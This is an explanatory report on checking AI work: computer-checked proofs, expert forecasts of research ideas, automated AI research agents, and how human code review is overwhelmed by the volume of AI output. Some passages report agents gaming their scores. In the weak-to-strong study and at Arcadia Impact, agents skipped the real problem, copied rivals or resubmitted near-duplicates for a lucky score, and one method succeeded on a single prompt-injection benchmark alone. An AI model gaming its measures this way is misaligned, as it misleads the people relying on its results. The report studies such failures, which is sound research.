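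OSVerify does much better than simply asking an AI model whether a proof is correct, but is far less reliable than a kernel. Its developers tested it on 94 AI-written solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them wrong, using deliberately weak models. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 58% of the wrong solutions. A vote among 16 separate judgements caught 36%. By the first section's formula, about 43% of the solutions OSVerify accepted would be wrong, compared with 63% of all the solutions tested.

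Human-written mathematics also contains mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare AI-written proofs with an error-free literature. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one by Castillo-Ramirez, who confirmed that all five were real. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, describe errors in FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Experts wrote the problems and their answers. After an AI-assisted review in 2026 found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, Epoch AI revised 135 and removed another 12.

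Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with their own set of 100 research-level questions. They removed three after an AI review and later corrected the answers to four others, changing three of them to the answer an AI model had given. In those three cases, anyone scoring the model against the original answer would have marked a correct response as wrong.

For comparison, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors within a day of its October release. None of the three had Lean code. They make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure includes only errors that readers found quickly. Liu reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen papers within days, and that about half of the collection was unverified when it came out.

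### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, a journalist at Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept it before anyone understood it, if the code passed its checks. People disagree about how much has been achieved when a proof is accepted but not yet understood.

On one view, a proof exists to guarantee that a theorem is true, and a kernel does this better than people can. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. When Hales submitted the original proof of the Kepler conjecture to a journal, the referees worked on it for years and then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. The formal proof resolved the remaining doubt. Fukui adds that journal refereeing only became standard in the twentieth century and that many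 mathematicians admit referees often don't check every step.

Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, once sent a journal a sixty-page proof about magic squares. The reviewer thought it was probably wrong, didn't look for the error, and advised formalising it in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean but formalised the proof with AI agents. One step had relied on an expression not being a perfect square as a formula, when it needed the expression never to have a square value. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but when t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. To formalise the step in Lean, Fukui had to write the missing claim down as an explicit assumption, and could then see that the manuscript didn't prove it.

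Others hold that truth is only part of what mathematicians want. William Thurston argued in 1994 that they aim for human understanding, and that a proof is valuable mainly for what it helps people understand. According to Torres, Terence Tao has ranked three AI-assisted results from that November day by how "digested" they are. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations first, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand, but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

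Fukui calls this gap an "understanding debt". A theorem can be established as true without anyone understanding its proof. But a method can help with the next problem only if somebody understands why it works, and mathematicians get little credit for explaining other people's proofs.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different uses of a proof. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a Lean certificate for a proof of the hypothesis would be enough to remove that assumption. But the certificate would be almost no help to someone who wants to adapt the argument to another function.

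The certificate also changes what it means to defer to an expert. Hardwig's principle relies on an expert who has the reasons, but in the Riemann case no expert had followed the argument. People had good reasons to think that a valid argument existed, and they could repeat the checks themselves. That seems better than relying on two referees who might have been tired, at least when the statement is as well established as this one. When the statement is new and complicated, understanding the proof is also useful because a reader may notice that it is suspiciously easy or never uses an assumption that ought to matter.

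Mathematicians soon began making the proof easier for people to read. Within five days, a rewritten version had cut it from 17 million lines to 112,827. There is also a 265-page guide for human readers, but it reduces the central step to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to write a version that people can read in full.

Computer-checked proof requires a claim that can be stated formally. Fukui points out that in medicine or the social sciences, whether a claim is correct depends on data and the world as well as the argument. Software can rerun the analysis behind a treatment, but it can't determine whether the original measurements captured what they were supposed to or whether a clinician's judgement was wise.

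## Judging whether a plan or research direction is sound

Deciding whether Newfoundland should pay its nurses retention bonuses also takes wise judgement. Checking citations, programs or proofs cannot settle the question.

### Why a plan is harder to check than a fact

The effect of a bonus appears late and is hard to separate from everything else that changes in the meantime. The minister also sees the result of only one plan. If the minister rejects the bonuses, nobody finds out whether they would have worked, so a checker's false alarm rate is almost impossible to measure for plans. It is easier to measure for citations, because a court can discover that someone wrongly rejected a genuine one.

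Luck also affects whether a plan succeeds. A sound plan can fail because of a pandemic, and a poor one can succeed because hospitals in the next province cut their pay. If good plans succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, someone who initially gives a plan a 50% chance of being good should raise that to only 60% after seeing it succeed.

Finally, people may disagree about the goal, or pick a measure that doesn't match it. Suppose (with invented figures) that the province has 1,000 nurses who work 36 hours a week, and that 100 of them resign each year. It asks an AI system for a plan to cut resignations. The system correctly finds that long hours are the main reason nurses leave, and proposes cutting the average week to 32 hours. The province does this, and resignations fall to 50, as the system predicted. At the end of the year, before any hiring, the province has 950 nurses instead of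 900. But they provide 30,400 hours of nursing a week instead of 32,400, so patients get about 6% less care.

A reviewer who checked each step would have found nothing wrong, because the research was accurate, the forecast came true and the plan met its target. The mistake was to measure success by resignations when the province wanted better care. Whether this was a mistake is itself arguable, because rested nurses may make fewer errors, and a union and a hospital manager could reasonably disagree about whether the plan had worked.

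Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from Jan Leike, treat crisp and fuzzy tasks as two ends of a spectrum. Deciding whether to count resignations, for example, is fuzzier than counting them. They add that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people do reliably even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show one. They worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

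Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose five safety tests of an AI system each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be close to 20%. The overall conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if each test report is accurate about its own uncertainty.

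### How well experts predict which ideas will work

Researchers can test how well experts judge research ideas by carrying out the ideas and comparing the results with what the experts expected. In an earlier study, experts rated proposals for research on language models and preferred those written by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those written by other experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. They assigned the ideas at random within topics each researcher had chosen, and didn't reveal who had written them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the results.

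| Average score out of ten | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and finished slightly behind on every score, although with 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that their scores fell further than those of the human ideas. For most of the scores, an idea's rating before the project was only weakly correlated with its rating afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was negative, so the proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to produce less exciting papers.

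The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that if the experiments succeeded, the project would be "worthy of acceptance at any conference", while admitting that it might not work at all. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. Some changes during the project may have hurt the AI ideas. Six of those ideas had called for people to rate the model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

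The later scores are still opinions, though better informed, and noise in both sets would weaken the correlation even if the reviewers had good judgement. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting a language model, and some came from an AI system that is now old. Today's systems might propose ideas that hold up better, but reviewers would still have to judge them before seeing results, which they had trouble doing here.

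Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used measured results instead of opinions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five natural language processing researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people on each pair, and took about nine minutes per judgement. The team also trained an AI system on the outcomes of earlier research.

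| Who made the prediction | Correct on 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The best experts' figure is inflated because the team chose them by their scores on the same pairs. The AI system beat the majority by only seven pairs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the level of agreement between NeurIPS reviewers. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The experts therefore shared few opinions about these pairs, and those they shared didn't help them pick the winners.

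Nine minutes with a written summary is much less than a research leader would spend on choosing a direction. The comparison was also hard, because both methods in each pair had been good enough to appear in a published paper. Experts may be much better at telling a hopeless idea from a promising one than at ranking two promising ones.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers also make many smaller decisions during a project, and AI models are getting better at these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test based on real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice sent the session off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the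 session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had chosen the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments where the human had room to improve. When it tried 127 other moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

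People who take a model's advice usually don't know which kind of moment they are in. If a share p of all moments are detours, the model's suggestion wins this share of the time:

**0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)**

This reaches 50% only when p is about 68%. The estimate is rough because the 20% describes the models in general, not Mythos Preview alone. Few researchers go wrong in two-thirds of their decisions, so on these figures, always following the model would be worse than always following the researcher. Asking the model for a second opinion could still help, especially when the researcher already suspects something is wrong.

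The judge knew what happened after the human's choice, which is useful evidence, but nobody carried out the AI's suggestion, so the judge had to guess where it would have led. Knowing the outcome could easily bias the judge towards the human's choice if it worked, or towards almost any alternative if it failed. The judge and the models it assessed were also all Claude models, which may have similar preferences. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments.

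### Automated research with a score to improve

AI agents can also carry out whole research projects, and they do best when people have already decided how to score them. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving agents at Anthropic an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems that know more than they do. The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers:

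**share recovered = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)**

The ceiling is the strong model's score when researchers train it on correct answers. For example, if the weak supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a strong model that recovered 97% of the gap would score 79.4%.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of it in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents designed their own experiments and could invent new methods, so this was a real research achievement on a well-defined task, though people had chosen the problem and how to score the results.

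The best method also did well on mathematics and programming data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. The team then took a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model, so a better implementation might work.

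Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it did not need the weak supervisor.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), took more precautions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

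The study included 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a part of the study more relevant to choosing a direction, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the starting point matters little when agents can test many alternatives against good measures. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because both groups had read the same survey of past research, and agents that received a human idea were free to drop it after a fair try.

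Choosing those measures matters much more. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the August study, highlights a test in which agents tried to improve a model's score on only one benchmark. It measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). As with the nurses' resignations, the work succeeded by its own measure, and only a different measure could show the problem. The researchers knew to look because they had other benchmarks for the same failure. A minister with a new kind of plan may not have a second measure to compare.

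### Automated research without a score

For open-ended research, somebody has to judge the finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had that paper's authors review what the agents wrote. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work in unusual depth, and the agents couldn't look up their answer.

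The study, published in July 2026, covered two papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate credit for experiments. The authors scored the resulting papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

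The agents did all the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but their judgement was worse. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments. On the second paper, the agent tested a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

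The agents also ran their own AI reviews, none of which recommended acceptance. These reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project. When one outside reviewing tool produced a more favorable review than the others, both agents gave that review too much weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI reviews concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how accurate their AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

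Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Two leaders of the project acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about rapid AI progress, and they would like to include collaborators who disagree. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. The team plans to test newer models, including Fable 5, which may well do better. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find the same division in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of work up to June 2026. AI is strongest on tasks that have an external check and weakest where the work needs novelty or scientific judgement.

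The authors who reviewed these papers knew the questions extremely well. People who supervise many automated projects will often only skim the logs, which can make a run look better or worse than it was. At Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, a researcher reported that a run with several Claude agents had gone well and that all of them had stayed focused. The team then asked the agents what they had been doing partway through the run. One had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping for a lucky score. The agents' answers could have been wrong, but the team also had a record of what each agent had submitted. In a different project, a researcher dismissed a whole run that turned out to include periods of useful work.

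In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost at once, then devised harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods.

### Letting people stop a flawed design

Reviewers can assess a project before it is finished. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether people could stop bad social science at checkpoints. Their AI agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose research questions, analysed data and wrote papers. The data came from four sources, including UK Biobank, a large health study, and population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

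In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the estimates. A person also had to approve the research question, the identification strategy (the argument for why a comparison shows cause and effect rather than correlation) and publication. Three experts who didn't know which system had produced each run found critical failures in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the others.

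The drop depends partly on how the researchers counted failures. When a person refused to approve a flawed study, the researchers recorded the problem as contained rather than as a failure. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from being published, but it doesn't mean that the agents produced a sound paper. Of the runs with checkpoints, 35% still lacked a credible identification strategy, compared with 69% of uninterrupted runs. The failure rate also leaves out any sound studies that people wrongly stopped.

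Another 80 runs separated the effect of the checkpoints from that of the fixed code:

| Runs with a critical failure | With human checkpoints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so one run changes it by five percentage points. Still, both measures seem to help, and they work best together.

One case shows how a person can judge a design before anyone relies on it. The agents proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural people, who had joined the scheme, with urban people, who had not. This comparison works only if inflammation would have changed the same way in both groups without the scheme. A standard statistical test showed that the groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers at first played this down, but the problem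 remained through several revisions, and the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the study.

The question "is this a good study?" is fuzzy, but the study relied on an assumption that software could test. Other plans also rely on testable assumptions. The bonuses for nurses will help only if some nurses would otherwise leave over pay. Before spending anything, the province could check this by surveying nurses who recently resigned. If hardly any mention pay, the minister has a good reason to reject the plan. If many do, the plan could still fail for another reason.

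### Track records, pilots and registered predictions

A minister might instead rely on planners whose earlier plans worked. This requires a long record when luck strongly affects the results. Suppose a good planner's plans succeed 60% of the time and a bad planner's 40%. Each success multiplies the odds that the planner is good by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the minister would need to see eight more successes than failures to be 95% sure that the planner is good. With a good planner, that takes 40 plans on average. A laboratory could collect such a record for an AI agent that runs short experiments, but no minister will see the results of 40 staffing plans.

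Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that resembles ordinary science, because people have a good record of evaluating it. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people can often evaluate only by thinking about it. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that science has made great progress, but they attribute this to repeated testing, which corrected many poor judgements by individuals. If they are right, the record of science is a much stronger reason to trust a field that keeps testing its ideas than to trust one expert's opinion of a new idea. The results of Si and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues are consistent with this.

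Small pilots allow some of that testing to happen earlier. The province could pay bonuses at ten randomly chosen hospitals and compare resignations with those at ten others, which a province-wide scheme wouldn't allow. But a pilot might succeed by attracting nurses from the other hospitals, which can't happen if every hospital pays the bonus. The Anthropic method that worked on small models but not on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar problem of scale.

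A pilot can also be too small, as the agents' hasty experiments were. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%. If researchers test the old and new methods on separate sets of 50 questions, the new one will appear no better about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions each, that happens about 1% of the time. Researchers who drop every idea that fails a 50-question test will therefore discard many good ones without learning which they were.

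People can also write down their predictions before the result is known. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators to do this. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance that the agents would produce some minor findings of interest to the authors. No paper earned a weak acceptance, but the agents did produce some minor findings of interest. Two outcomes are far too few to show who has good judgement, but a written record prevents people from claiming later that they had expected the result. Chen and colleagues similarly required their agents to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its score, and didn't let them change the description afterwards.

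### Training judgement on past outcomes

An AI system might be able to learn judgement from enough recorded outcomes. Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Before training, its accuracy was little above chance. After training on 6,000 past pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones. The team checked whether it was simply favouring newer, longer or more complicated ideas, and found at most a slight bias. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models.

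The evidence is weaker for unpublished ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons drawn from the projects that researchers had carried out for Si's study, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Still, this accuracy would be useful if the figure holds up. Suppose a laboratory has time to try only one idea from each of 100 pairs, at 103 hours per idea. It would spend 10,300 hours whether it chose at random or used the system, but with the system it would pick the better idea in about 64 pairs instead of 50.

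The system gives its prediction without a reliable explanation. When the team trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy stayed at about 48%. A research manager could use the more accurate version to decide what to try first, but would have no argument to examine if the prediction went against a favourite project.

This kind of training also needs thousands of cases in which somebody tried both options and measured the results in the same way. AI research has them because authors routinely compare their methods with older ones on shared benchmarks. No such collection exists for provincial staffing plans. For some decisions, collecting the cases would be dangerous. For example, a developer would have to release some unsafe AI systems to learn from experience which powerful systems are safe to release. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note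 by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that parts of alignment research may have no safe way to get feedback from outcomes.

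## When AI output exceeds the time available for review

Even a reviewer with excellent judgement needs time to check work. If a minister's adviser works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to check a staffing plan properly, the adviser can check at most 20 plans a week. If AI systems produce 100 plans a week, at least 80 will go without a proper check.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, says how much a whole process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If review takes a share r of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, the process speeds up by a factor of

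**1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)**

Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which are review, so the review share r is 20%. If AI makes the other eight hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes that work instant, the job still takes two hours, so the speedup can't exceed fivefold.

Even a fivefold gain requires the people who used to do the work to start reviewing it. Suppose a team of eight writers and two reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, finishes 40 of these jobs a week. If writing becomes instant and all ten people review, they finish 200. If only the original two review, the team still finishes 40, and the unread drafts pile up. AI-written drafts may also take longer to review. At three hours each instead of two, all ten people would finish 133.

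The law assumes that somebody reviews every job. An organisation can always go faster by reviewing less.

### A model of what people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task two costs:

**cost to automate = i / K**

**cost to verify = w · t / S**

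Here i is the task's rank, K is the available computing power combined with the knowledge AI systems can draw on, w is the checker's wage, and S is the checker's experience. The delay t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, which might be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for an investment in a start-up.

AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than the wage. People can afford to verify the task when checking it costs less than a budget B, the most anyone would pay to make sure the work is right. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks AI takes over minus the share people can afford to verify. Tasks that meet both conditions make up the verifiable share.

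Suppose people have time to check the easiest 60% of tasks, AI can cheaply do the easiest 50%, and computing power then doubles.

| Share of all tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do cheaply | 50% | 100% |
| People can afford to check | 60% | 60% |
| Measurability gap | −10% | 40% |
| Verifiable share (both) | 50% | 60% |
| AI can do cheaply, but people can't afford to check | 0% | 40% |

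More computing power lowers the cost to automate, which raises the first row until AI can do everything. It doesn't change the cost to verify, so the second row stays the same. The verifiable share can't exceed the second row, so once that share reaches 60%, further growth in AI adds only work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use much of that work anyway, because the companies keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm.

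The paper describes the cost of verification as limited by biology, but in its own formula the cost also falls if checkers gain experience or the result becomes known sooner. The paper recommends both, through simulated practice and better monitoring tools. Computing power can also help directly. Software checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour, which no expert could have done.

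Catalini and colleagues count a check as part of doing the work once it is automatic, like a software test. They define "verification" as the checking that still needs a person, so computing power unsurprisingly doesn't make it cheaper. Their model doesn't establish how much checking is left for people or how fast that amount shrinks, which is what matters in practice. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific journals, but states that its predicted collapse depends on human capacity staying fixed. It proposes that AI systems raise that capacity by rerunning the code behind papers.

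Checking could also become more expensive. If an expert works twice as fast but earns three times the wage, each check costs 50% more. In the model, experience comes from practice and fades without it. If automation permanently halves the time people spend practising, their experience eventually halves, and at the same wage each check costs twice as much. This formalizes Catalini's warning about automating entry-level work.

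The formula for the cost to verify also leaves out the number of items. A check that is affordable once is affordable a million times, unless experts become scarce and their wages rise. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) includes volume directly. If software can do a share m of the checking, and people have time for a share h of the rest, then:

**share checked = m + (1 − m)h**

In the paper's example, software checks 20% of the work and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubled and the number of checkers stayed the same, people could check only a quarter of the rest, and the total share checked would fall to 40%. The formula measures only checking capacity, not how much of the unchecked work is wrong.

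### How much the load has grown

Most of the measurements come from software, where companies record who wrote and reviewed each change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Line counts are a more reasonable measure of a reviewer's load, since a reviewer has to read every line whether or not it is valuable. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It describes a similar problem in security, where its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws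 within weeks, and fixing them became the slow step.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. In the quarters with the most AI use, developers merged 16.2% more changes, and the median time a change spent in review was 441.5% higher. The number of changes merged without any review also rose, by 31.3%. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

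Faros also reports 242.7% more incidents, such as outages, per merged change, but only 57.9% more incidents per month. If both figures described the same teams, the number of merged changes would have fallen by more than half, which doesn't fit with developers merging more changes. The figures may cover different companies, since Faros includes any measure for which at least six companies supplied data. Faros had no comparison group, so other changes over the two years could explain part of the rise. Its figures are reasonable evidence that reviews take longer, but weak evidence of how much damage this does.

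*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by university researchers, analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of changes they merged, and they roughly managed it within ten months. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

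These percentages make it sound as though people did less reviewing. Converting them into numbers of changes gives a different impression:

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI tools reviewed 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, but this pattern is what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

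He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are crude measures that can miss outages, undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the earlier review may also not have been catching serious errors, in which case the company lost little by dropping it. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

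Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Multiplying these figures suggests that people wrote 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before, on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for contributors with an average over all changes. Accounts that submitted changes in bulk got the least attention, and at one point people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from these accounts.

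*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Compared with the time before AI-written code, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

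There is much less evidence from other kinds of work. *Botsitting*, a blog post by rawveg, describes a survey of 6,000 office workers by the AI company Glean. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours supplying it with context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. Only part of those 6.4 hours is checking, and the figures are self-reported and come from a company that sells AI tools.

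### What overloaded reviewers do

If 50 pieces of work arrive each week and a team can review only 40, 520 will be waiting after a year, and a new piece will wait 13 weeks for review. Few organisations accept that delay, so reviewers skim, check a sample, concentrate on the most important work, or approve things unread. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive far faster than anyone can verify them, approval remains a formal requirement but increasingly rests on indirect signals. In software, passing tests are an obvious example.

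We can compare these responses using the invented jobs from the earlier example about checking. The AI gets a fifth of the jobs wrong. A one-hour check catches 60% of errors, and a five-hour check catches 95%. A missed error wastes 20 hours on an ordinary job and 200 on a high-stakes one. Suppose 100 jobs arrive, ten of them high-stakes, and the reviewer has 50 hours.

| How the reviewer spends the time | Expected hours lost to missed errors |
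|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 760 |
| Checks ten random jobs thoroughly | 688 |
| Checks 50 random jobs quickly | 532 |
| Checks the ten high-stakes jobs thoroughly | 380 |

Thoroughly checking a few random jobs does little good because most of the errors are in jobs the reviewer never opens. Quick checks of more jobs work better because the first hour spent checking a job catches more errors than any later hour. Triage, which puts the most effort where an error would do the most harm, works best.

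But triage relies on recognising the high-stakes jobs. If five of the ten high-stakes jobs look routine and the reviewer thoroughly checks five ordinary jobs instead, the expected loss rises to 551 hours, slightly worse than with quick checks at random. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke something in how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after accepting the change.

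Code reviewers used to give a lighter check to colleagues whose code usually worked. Several people interviewed by Newman and colleagues said this no longer works when they don't know how closely a colleague looked at the AI's output. One said every change now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code".

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recommends deciding how much review a change gets by how much damage it could do. A change to a settings file gets an automatic check and a glance. Code that handles payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person responsible for that system. Osmani also describes Kun Chen, an experienced developer who works alone, releases about 40 changes a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen puts the effort into detailed plans before the AI agents start, and an automated check examines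 the code before it is merged. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone without a large team or an old system to maintain, but thinks it would go badly at a company with many users.

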